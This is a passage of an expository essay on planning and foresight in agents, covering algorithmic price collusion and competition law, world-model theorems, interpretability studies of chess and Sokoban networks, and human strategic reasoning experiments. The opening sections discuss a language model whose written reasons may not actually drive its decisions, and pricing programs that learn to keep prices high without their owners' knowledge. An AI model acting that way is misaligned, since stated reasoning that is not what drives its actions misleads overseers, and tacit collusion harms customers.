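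Suppose a model writes, "If I cut my price, my rival will match it and we will both earn less," and then leaves its price alone. The sentence describes a consequence, could be false, and gives a reason not to cut the price. If it also influenced the price, the model meets every condition for representing consequences, and it has planned by weighing a price cut against leaving the price alone. But the model was trained on many business articles that warn against price wars, and it might have produced both the sentence and the high price because they usually go together, without the sentence influencing the price. Fish and colleagues cite a paper on this problem, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

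Two experiments would help test whether the model plans. One is to tell it that its rival is a simple program that will always charge 1.78. A model that plans should undercut at once, while one that repeats the usual warnings should keep its price high. The other is to edit the written reasons before the model chooses a price, so that they predict that the rival won't notice a price cut, and leave everything else the same. If the price doesn't change, the original prediction probably wasn't what kept it high, though the model might still plan without writing anything down. The written reasons are useful evidence about planning only once someone has checked that the price depends on them.

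### What competition law looks for

Whether high prices come from a plan matters in competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Both provisions were written for people who communicate or at least know they are coordinating.

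*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that United States law generally permits coordination without communication, as well as high prices set by independent programs that never communicate. Until then, American cases on pricing algorithms had involved agreements between people. In the Topkins case, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and programmed their pricing software to carry out the agreement. Like Volkswagen's engineers, the sellers had made the plan themselves, so a court did not need to ask what the software foresaw.

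The law has more difficulty when two firms independently install learning programs and their profits rise. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed identifying collusion by programs from strategies that reward and punish, whether or not anyone agreed to them. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues called for a policy change to deal with programs that learn to collude without their owners' knowledge. Harrington's test does not require foresight, so it could apply to a program that has learned win-stay, lose-shift.

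A law that targeted only punishment would miss programs that keep prices high without punishing anyone. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning programs can settle permanently on such prices. Customers pay too much in either case, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that the harm comes from the prices, not the rules that produce them. But a law against all high prices would also catch firms that charge more because their product is better.

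Market data alone seldom show which kind of case a court is dealing with. One study found that pricing software raised the margins of German petrol stations only where a station had local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. As Calvano and colleagues note, such studies typically can't identify how the software did so. An authority could instead obtain the programs and test them in a simulated market, an option it doesn't have when people set the prices.

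The right remedy also depends on what the tests find. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to detect and dismantle the punishments that keep prices high, which will achieve little if there are none. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disturbing the pairing, for example by making firms retrain their programs. That would lower prices for a time, but programs that keep learning can return to high prices, so an authority might have to intervene repeatedly.

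## Does success across many tasks require a model of consequences?

The pricing programs did well with the partner they had trained with and badly with a new one. Stored values and fixed rules can be enough for a single task, but they seem less likely to be enough for mastering many different tasks. A shopkeeper who could achieve any goal we set, such as keeping two rivals out for a year or driving away exactly one of three, would seem to need to know what his actions lead to. Researchers have tried to prove something like this since 1970, and more recently have looked inside neural networks for signs of such knowledge.

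### Good regulators

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the classic attempt to show that successful regulation requires a model. A regulator, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower, is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. Their theorem is that, of the regulators that make this entropy as low as possible, the simplest always responds to the same event in the same way. They wrote this as a mapping *h*: *S* → *R* from events in the system to the regulator's responses.

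Suppose the temperature outdoors is 0, 10 or 20 degrees, and a heater can add 20, 10 or nothing. The house stays at 20 degrees if the heater adds 20 when it is 0 outside, 10 when it is 10, and nothing when it is 20. This rule is the mapping from weather to response. The best regulator needs such a mapping. If a heater sometimes responded to the same weather in ways that led to different indoor temperatures, shifting its responses towards the more common temperature would make the outcomes less varied, so the heater wouldn't be optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all responses to the same weather lead to the same temperature, and we can keep one and drop the rest.

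The proof is sound, but it shows only that the regulator needs no randomness. Conant and Ashby call the result a model because the regulator's actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". The heater's rule can't predict tomorrow's weather, or how cold the house would get if the heater broke down. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping could even give the same response to every event. If the house were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees in any weather, a heater that never came on would count as a model of the weather. Low entropy doesn't mean the outcome is good, either, since a stronger heater that kept the house at 40 degrees would score just as well.

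Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that one could make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports that critics have objected both to the loose definitions and to a proof that does not clearly establish the claim in the title. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version with a clearer meaning, in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the theorem guarantees only that this interpretation is possible, and a simpler one may be more useful. The regulator is in this respect much like the thermostat to which Dennett was willing to attribute a belief.

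### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an agent that succeeds at many goals instead of one. They assume a world with a finite number of situations, in which each action leads to other situations with fixed probabilities. The agent has at least two actions, can always see which situation it is in, and can get from any situation to any other.

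A simple goal is to reach some situation, or to take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a set of alternatives, any one of which counts as success. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It is competent up to depth *n*, with a failure rate of δ, if its chance of achieving any goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent reaches its decisions.

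They prove that the choices of any such agent reveal how its world works. Let *p* be the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain next situation. For any *n* above 1, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate *p* with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A shopkeeper who fights price wars against ten rivals in turn can illustrate the method. Each price war has a 0.6 probability of driving the rival out, but the observer doesn't know this. Before the first one, the observer offers the shopkeeper a choice between two goals, that at most *k* rivals leave or that more than *k* leave. The shopkeeper hangs out a blue or red sign to show which goal he is aiming for. If he is as successful as possible, he always picks the more likely one.

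| *k* | Chance that at most *k* leave | Chance that more than *k* leave | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | More than 4 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 6 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | At most 7 |

As *k* rises, his choice switches at 6. This happens only if *p* is between about 0.55 and 0.64, so the observer has learned roughly how well price wars work without seeing one. With 100 rivals, the switch would come at 60, and *p* would have to be between about 0.595 and 0.605.

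If the shopkeeper is less reliable, his switch gives a less precise estimate of *p*. When δ is 0.5, for example, he may choose a goal that is only half as likely as the other, so he could choose either at *k* = 5 and *k* = 6. Longer sequences make the estimate more precise. By the formula, even if an agent succeeded only a tenth as often as it could on goals about 1,900 steps deep, its choices would reveal a probability of 0.6 to within 0.05.

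The procedure resembles Savage's bets, but here the observer learns about the world as well as the agent, because the agent could not succeed so often unless its choices fit the real probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The observer could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

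### Short-sighted agents, rare events and rivals who learn

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a shopkeeper wants his rival gone by next month and doesn't care what happens afterwards. If fighting achieves this with probability 0.6 and sharing with probability 0.2, he needs to know only that fighting is better. He would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, no procedure can extract even rough limits on the individual probabilities from its choices. The agent needs only a ranking of its actions, which stored values can supply.

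Even far-sighted agents can be ignorant of rare events. If an event's probability *p* is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than *p*. The theorem therefore allows such an agent to behave as if the event never happens. This matters for deterrence because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

Games don't fit the assumptions easily. A rival who remembers earlier price wars does not respond with fixed probabilities unless we count his memory as part of the situation, and then the shopkeeper would have to be able to see that memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world, which should make it easier to apply to games. Bankruptcy is also a difficulty, because a shopkeeper who has lost his premises can't return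 to where he started.

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) addresses this case. As Richens and colleagues summarize the result, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. This is more than an agent needs to achieve many goals in an unchanging world. Suppose bread and cheese sales always rise and fall together. A grocer can plan his orders without knowing whether bread buyers pick up cheese or cheese buyers pick up bread. But if the bakery closes, he needs to know which is true to predict his cheese sales.

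### A model that nobody consults

The main objection to treating these theorems as evidence of foresight is that an observer may recover a model that the agent never uses. An astronomer could work out much about the moon's orbit from a fisherman's tide timetable, but the fisherman can use the timetable without knowing anything about the moon. Likewise, the shopkeeper might be following only a rule to hang out the red sign when *k* is 5 or less and the blue sign otherwise. An observer can calculate *p* from his choices, but this doesn't show that he used any estimate of *p* to make them.

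Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The phrase "world model" makes this difference easy to miss. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of the phrase for many kinds of system, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

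The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of success without thought in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour, with one side's replies in the style of, say, his Aunt Bertha. A machine stores these conversations. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disagrees and argues that what the machine says, not how it works, shows that it lacks intelligence.

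One objection to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted more carefully and arrived at more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries, although the observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides of one Planck length, a tiny unit from physics. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was criticizing a definition of intelligence. That is a good defense of his criticism, but it doesn't help explain how an actual animal or program manages to do so many things.

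Even a very small world has too many goals for a table to list them all. The world with 20 situations and five actions has 100 situation-action pairs. A simple goal can name any set of these pairs and any of three deadlines, which gives 3 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁰, simple goals. There are about 10³⁰⁶ ways to put ten of them in sequence.

The argument from size is weaker when applied to the step from the theorem to foresight, because the proof uses only a few of these goals. To recover one probability, the observer needs only the agent's choices between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" for each value of *k*. With 100 tries for each probability, recovering all 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 would take about 200,000 choices. An ordinary laptop could store these choices and the best route from every situation to every other. An observer could then recover an accurate model of the laptop's world from its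 choices, even though it forecast nothing when it acted.

We would still want to know where the table came from. McDermott argues that a programmer could in principle produce Block's table automatically, by optimizing a program that models a human mind, and that we couldn't dismiss the result as no more intelligent than a toaster. If a planner's decisions filled the laptop's table, the planner foresaw the consequences before the laptop acted. But trial and error could have produced the same table. To find out whether an agent uses forecasts, we therefore have to look at how it produces its choices.

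### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs have traditionally searched through possible moves and replies. Leela Chess Zero combines such a search with a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It processes each position only once, without any search, yet its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600. Since it had learned from searches by an earlier version, it might have picked up patterns that usually go with good moves, without looking ahead.

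Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In each, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network has a separate set of activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the activations for the square where the player's second move lands should affect its choice of first move.

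To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered board. Replacing the activations midway through the network for the follow-up's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

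Jenner and colleagues also made a much smaller intervention in one of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. They set to zero the single number that controls the flow of information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

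Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to read the follow-up move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the network had random settings. This result alone would show only that the information was present, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. However, they selected difficult puzzles, where looking ahead is especially useful, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

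Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. When a position offered two good lines and Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one, the network often switched to the other, which is closer to planning. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though they were faint at that distance and varied a lot with the type of position.

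The evidence that the network foresees its opponent's moves is weaker. Overwriting the square of the opponent's reply had a smaller effect in both studies, although Cruz could read some information about the reply from the activations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. A follow-up is usually good only against a particular reply, so the network must take the reply into account somehow, but nobody has shown that it works out what the opponent will do.

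### When look-ahead loses

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the same network sometimes looks ahead and then plays something else. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of them the network played a quiet move instead.

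Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. The forecast also seems to have been right, because in 97 per cent of cases the part of the network that predicts the game's result rated the position after the winning move higher. The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned a general bias towards safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

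The network's forecast doesn't always determine its move. In these puzzles, the forecast raised the probability of the winning move, but not enough to outweigh the network's bias toward safe moves.

### Plans in a box-pushing program

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a single-player game in which the player must push four boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by model-free methods, without a built-in model of how boxes move. They counted a system as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

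For each square of the grid, Bush and colleagues could read from the network's activations whether the player was going to step there and from which direction, and whether the player was going to push a box off the square and which way. Together, these predictions formed routes that linked boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before moving, the network's plans became more accurate.

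Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes. Without intervention, the network took the short path. They then changed its activations by adding the pattern for "never step here" along the short path and the pattern for stepping onto the start of the long one. The network now solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they changed. It did so in only about 30 per cent when they added random patterns of similar strength. A similar intervention on a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

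These interventions show convincingly that the plans guide the network's actions. The evidence that it evaluates plans by their consequences is less direct, consisting mainly of examples in which it abandoned a bad route. Still, merely reacting to the look of the board would not explain why the network revised its route while standing still.

"Model-free" therefore describes how a program was trained, and a program trained that way may still have learned a model. The pricing programs stored only values and could not represent a plan. A large network trained on rewards alone can represent one and may learn to do so. The Sokoban network pursued only one kind of goal, so the theorem about general agents did not imply that it had a model. The laptop's table, by contrast, would meet every condition used in the proof without ever planning a move.

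## How often people reason strategically, compared with economic theory

People can plan, and experiments can measure how often they do so in games and how far ahead they look. Game theory sets a high standard if we read it as a description of how people think. In a game that nobody has played before, the players can't have reached an equilibrium through learning or selection. So to reach one, each would have to work out what the others will do, knowing that they are reasoning in the same way, and follow that reasoning to its end.

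### Guessing what others will guess

In the guessing game, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so she picks 33. If she expects them to reason the same way, she picks two-thirds of 33, which is 22. Further steps of this reasoning lead her to 15, 10 and 7, and her picks approach 0. Everybody picking 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by switching to another number while the others stay at 0.

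Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 German marks. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody picked 0. Almost half the guesses were near 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth were at a later step. Other groups had to aim for half the average, and their guesses were lower, shifted towards 25 and 12.5. The same steps predict this shift, which would not have happened if people had just picked a favourite number.

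Two-thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a player who reasoned two steps did well and one who picked 0 would have lost. Players may therefore stop early because they forecast other people's choices well, not because they are unable to reason further. Education and rank made less difference than one might expect. In *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (1997) set the target at 70 per cent of the average and tried the game on many groups. Portfolio managers averaged 24, economists with doctorates 27, American high school students 32, and a group of chief executives, company presidents and board chairmen 38. Camerer, Ho and Chong later found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

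Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. In the four groups aiming for two-thirds of the average, the median guess fell from about 33 to between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that people reasoned more deeply as they played. The most common guess stayed at about two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average. The changes were better described by a simpler rule, that people who had guessed too high relative to the last average tended to aim lower next time, and those who had guessed too low tended to aim higher. About 73 per cent of the changes fitted this rule. A group can therefore approach the equilibrium even though hardly any of its members have reasoned all the way to it.

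### What bargainers looked at

A player who guesses 22 may have reasoned through two steps, or may have picked the number because it is their birthday. To learn more about how players reason, experimenters have hidden the numbers needed for the game and recorded which ones the players look up.

Camerer and Johnson (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, used a game in which two players divide $5. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and she makes the next offer. If the first player refuses that, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and he makes the last offer. If she refuses the last offer, both get nothing. The solution comes from working backward, as in Selten's argument about the chain store. In the last round, the first player could offer a cent and keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, the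 second player therefore has to offer him about $1.25 and can keep the rest. So in the first round he needs to offer her only $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 1998) reports an average first offer of $2.11. A player might offer that much because he is generous, because he fears a refusal, or because he never considered the later rounds. The three sums were in boxes on a computer screen, which opened one at a time when a player moved the cursor over them, so the experimenters could check whether he had looked at the sums for the later rounds.

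According to Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, the bargainers spent 60 to 75 per cent of their looking time on the first sum, 20 to 30 per cent on the second and 5 to 10 per cent on the third. They mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones, the opposite of the order in which the solution unfolds. In 19 per cent of trials they never opened the second box, and in 10 per cent they never opened the third. (Those are Camerer's figures. Crawford gives the same percentages as shares of people, but Camerer helped run the experiment.)

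A player who hasn't seen a sum can't have calculated with it, though he might still have had a rough idea of it, since the sums varied only slightly from game to game. Unopened boxes are therefore good evidence that a player didn't calculate exactly, but weaker evidence that he gave no thought to later rounds. Players who looked at the later sums more often also tended to make offers closer to the equilibrium, though Crawford describes the correlation as weak.

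To separate fairness from failure to calculate, the experimenters had people bargain with a computer program that they knew would play the equilibrium. This lowered the average offer only from $2.11 to $1.84. After people were taught to reason backward, their average offer to the program fell to $1.22. Playing against a program therefore accounts for 27 cents of the 89-cent drop, and instruction for 62. The 27 cents can't all be due to fairness, because the program also removed doubt about how the opponent would respond. The instruction may also have shown people what the experimenters hoped to see. Even so, most people could evidently reason backward after a short lesson, and hadn't done so before.

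The lesson covered the reasoning but not how to open the boxes, yet afterwards people opened them in roughly backward order. This supports treating the search order as evidence of how people think. Crawford concedes that someone could read the sums in any order, memorize them and then calculate, in which case the search order would not be evidence of their reasoning. But most people in such experiments look a number up again instead of remembering it.

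Whether a player should accept a first offer depends on what would follow a refusal, so later rounds matter even if they are never played, just as the prospect of a price war can keep a rival away. Camerer's suggestion that ignoring those rounds was sensible, because nearly 90 per cent of the games ended with the first offer, is therefore only half convincing. A better defence of the untrained bargainers is that their partners hadn't reasoned through the later rounds either. In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) found that when trained people bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, at about $1.68.

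### Other people's payoffs

The bargaining experiment measures how far ahead people look. Games shown as tables of payoffs are better for testing whether people consider what the other player wants. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (1998) had people play such games with every payoff hidden until they clicked on it. Players who expected a random opponent made the same choices as optimists, who went for the highest payoff in the table. The researchers could use the clicks to tell them apart, because an optimist only has to find the highest payoff, in any order, while a player who expects a random opponent has to compare her payoffs action by action. Using both choices and clicks, they estimated that 90 per cent of people were either at level 1, expecting a random opponent, or one step above it at level 2.

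Costa-Gomes and Crawford later designed a two-player guessing game that distinguishes these rules more clearly. Suppose a player may guess from 100 to 500 and her partner from 300 to 900. She earns more the closer she is to 0.7 times his guess, and he earns more the closer he is to 1.3 times hers. At level 1, she expects him to average 600, so she guesses 420. At level 2, she thinks he expects her to average 300 and will guess 390, so she guesses 273. In equilibrium, she guesses 210 and he guesses 300, the lowest number he is allowed.

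Each person played 16 games of this kind, with different limits and targets. Of 88 people, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Twenty of them followed level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. Hundreds of guesses were possible in each game, so such close matches are very unlikely to be luck. Crawford adds that the order in which people looked up the numbers was enough to identify the method used by a large minority.

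The 20 people at level 1 ignored their partners' targets, so their rule is nonstrategic under Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition. On the inside view, they could still count as strategic if they chose their guesses by the results they expected, even if their forecast of the other person's guess was crude.

Steingold and Johnson-Laird (2002), in *Naive Strategic Thinking*, tested whether people notice when they lack information about the other player. They showed 20 Princeton students tables that contained only their own payoffs, and asked whether they had all the information they needed to play. In most of the games, the best choice depended on what the other player would do. Only five students asked for the other player's payoffs in more than half the games, and they asked no more often when they needed those payoffs than when they didn't. In a later version with real opponents and a chance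 to win money, two out of ten students who saw only their own payoffs usually asked for more information.

The question may have misled some of the students, because a student who assumes that the experimenter has supplied whatever the task requires will say yes without thinking hard. But a different group saw only their partners' payoffs, and most of them refused to play, so they did notice missing information when it concerned their own payoffs.

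### Predicting somebody who predicts you

In 2002 the psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang studied games in which a player has to predict an opponent who is predicting her. Meijering, Taatgen and colleagues give an example of such a game in *Modeling inference of mental states*. We will call the two players Mia and Leo. Mia takes the first and third turns, and Leo takes the second. On each turn, the player can stop the game or let it continue.

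| How the game ends | Mia gets | Leo gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mia stops at her first turn | 3 | 2 |
| Leo stops | 4 | 3 |
| Mia stops at her second turn | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 1 | 4 |

Leo would like the 4 in the last row. If Mia considers only this, she expects him to continue, which would leave her with 2 at best, so she stops at once and takes 3. But Leo can see that Mia would stop at her second turn, because 2 is better than 1, leaving him with only 1. He will therefore stop at his turn and take 3, so Mia should let the game continue, and she will earn 4. Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, call the shallower reasoning myopic and the fuller reasoning predictive.

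Hedden and Zhang found that people tended to begin with the myopic kind and only gradually adopt the other. Meijering and colleagues suspected that the practice games partly caused this. In those 24 games, Leo's best choice never depended on Mia's second turn, so a myopic player always did well. When people moved on to harder games after this training, their accuracy dropped and then slowly recovered. Another group, which practised on four games with one decision, eight with two and eight with three, did better in the harder games.

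A player could solve these games without thinking about Leo's mind, by comparing 2 with 1, then 3 with 1, then 4 with 3. Meijering and colleagues report evidence that people do more than this. People found it harder to predict what an opponent would predict than to make a simpler decision that required the same comparisons. If they had only been comparing numbers, the two tasks should have been equally hard.

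Meijering and colleagues also wrote a program that reproduces the pattern of learning. It starts with a simple rule that ignores the opponent. When this fails, it treats the opponent as following the same rule, and if that fails too, as reasoning about the program in turn. If people learn like this, they combine foresight with trial and error, using past failures to learn how much foresight a game requires.

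### Close to equilibrium without the sums

In penalty kicks, professional footballers do almost exactly what an equilibrium requires, though few of them can have calculated it. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the kicker and goalkeeper in effect choose a side at the same moment. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 kicks in 2003. These are the percentages that scored:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
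|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kicker shoots right | 92.9 | 69.9 |

A kicker who always chose his better side, the right, would soon meet goalkeepers who always went right. In equilibrium, each player mixes the two sides so that the other does equally well with either. If the kicker shoots left with probability *x*, the goalkeeper concedes a goal on 58.3*x* + 92.9(1 − *x*) per cent of kicks by going left and 95.0*x* + 69.9(1 − *x*) per cent by going right. These are equal when *x* is about 0.385, and kickers actually shot left 40.0 per cent of the time. The corresponding calculation for goalkeepers gives 42.0 per cent, and they went left 42.3 per cent of the time.

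Palacios-Huerta also found that a player's choices didn't depend on his previous ones, which is hard to achieve because most people who try to be random alternate too much. He tested 42 players separately and found that few did noticeably better on one side than the other. Some players had only a few dozen kicks, so the test could have missed modest differences. Still, the players fit the theory impressively well, much like Friedman's billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had solved the equations. Trial and error could produce this fit, because a kicker who scores more often on the left will shoot there more often until goalkeepers adjust.

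In 2014 Christopher Martin, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported similar results for chimpanzees in Japan. Two chimpanzees at separate touch screens each chose left or right. One, the matcher, won food if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed. For example, suppose the matcher gets 3 pieces for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right, while the other gets 2 for any mismatch. In equilibrium, the matcher still chooses each side half the time despite the larger reward on the left, while the other animal shifts to choosing left only a quarter of the time. At that rate the matcher expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 of a piece from choosing left and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from choosing right.

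The chimpanzees' choices were very close to the equilibrium rates, closer than those of two groups of people who played under similar conditions. Their choices also shifted as the theory predicts when the experimenters changed the rewards. The chimpanzees couldn't have started by solving the game, because nobody had told them what their opponents could win. They had to rely on what they saw and won as they played. An animal that moves to the right after losing too often on the left can approach the equilibrium without representing why the left has become a bad choice. Martin and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees may have a specialized ability to adjust during competition. That ability might include some foresight, but we can't tell from the rates alone.

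### Do experts take the skill with them?

Footballers who understand why they should mix their shots should be able to do the same in another game, while those who have only learned what works against goalkeepers should not. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional footballers play a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick, and found that they played close to equilibrium and much better than students. Two years later Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested footballers in the United States, along with poker and bridge players, and found no such advantage in the laboratory. Even if the skill did transfer, this would not prove that the players understood it, because a habit of being unpredictable might carry over without any understanding.

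There is a similar dispute about how chess players play the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can either take the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or pass. The first player can take 4, leaving 1 for the other. If he passes, the second can take 8 and leave 2, then the first can take 16 and leave 4, then the second can take 32 and leave 8. If both players pass every time, the first gets 64 and the second 16. At the last turn, the second player would take 32 rather than pass and get 16. The first player would therefore take 16 at the turn before. By the same reasoning, he should take 4 at the start.

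Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) reported that about 69 per cent of chess players at tournaments took the money at once in the centipede game, as did every grandmaster. But Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, found that world-class chess players virtually never did, and behaved much like students.

However, even a player who can work backward perfectly should pass if he suspects that his opponent is a little generous, or that she suspects he is. If the first player thinks that his opponent will pass with probability *r*, and plans to take 16 if she does, passing is worth 2(1 − *r*) + 16*r* = 2 + 14*r*, which is more than 4 if *r* exceeds 1/7. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory experiment, chess players were more likely to take the money early against each other than against students, so their choices seem to have depended on their opponents.

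Levitt and colleagues regard the centipede game as a poor test for this reason, and also used a race to 100. In one version, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who leaves the total at 90 is sure to win, and a player who leaves it at any earlier multiple of 10 can be sure of getting to 90. This works whatever the opponent does or believes. Many of the chess players found the solution, so their ability to reason backward seems to extend beyond chess, but it isn't enough to predict how a stranger will play.

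### What makes people look further ahead

Higher stakes improve strategic reasoning less than economists might hope. Quadrupling the prize in Camerer's guessing game moved players' guesses only slightly closer to 0. In a much larger test, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues analysed 10,071 rounds of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right* for their 2026 paper, *High-stakes failures of backward induction*. The winner of each round gets a chance at prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. Three contestants in turn spin a wheel marked from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. Each may spin a second time and add the two results. The highest total wins, but anybody who goes over 100 is out.

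Suppose the first contestant spins 65, and count any tie as a win for her. If she had only one opponent, she would win 42 per cent of the time by stopping and 26 per cent by spinning again. With two opponents, the figures are 18 and 20 per cent, so she should spin again. A contestant who considers only the next opponent will therefore stop too soon.

First contestants very often stopped too early. In the harder situations, where their first spin was close to the point at which they should stop, they should have spun again 49 per cent of the time but did so only 23 per cent of the time. Second contestants, who have only one opponent left, made fewer mistakes, and they stopped too early almost as often as they spun again when they should have stopped. A dislike of being knocked out by their own spin would also make people stop early, but this explanation fitted the second contestants' choices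 poorly. Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimated that about 41 per cent of contestants looked only one step ahead.

This share fell from 65 per cent in the first part of the four decades to 18 per cent in the last. Some kind of experience must have helped, though it could hardly have been each contestant's own. Later contestants may have thought harder, or they may have watched the show for years and picked up a rule of thumb, such as "spin again below 70", which gives the right answer without any forecast. The estimate of how far people looked ahead is based only on their choices, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

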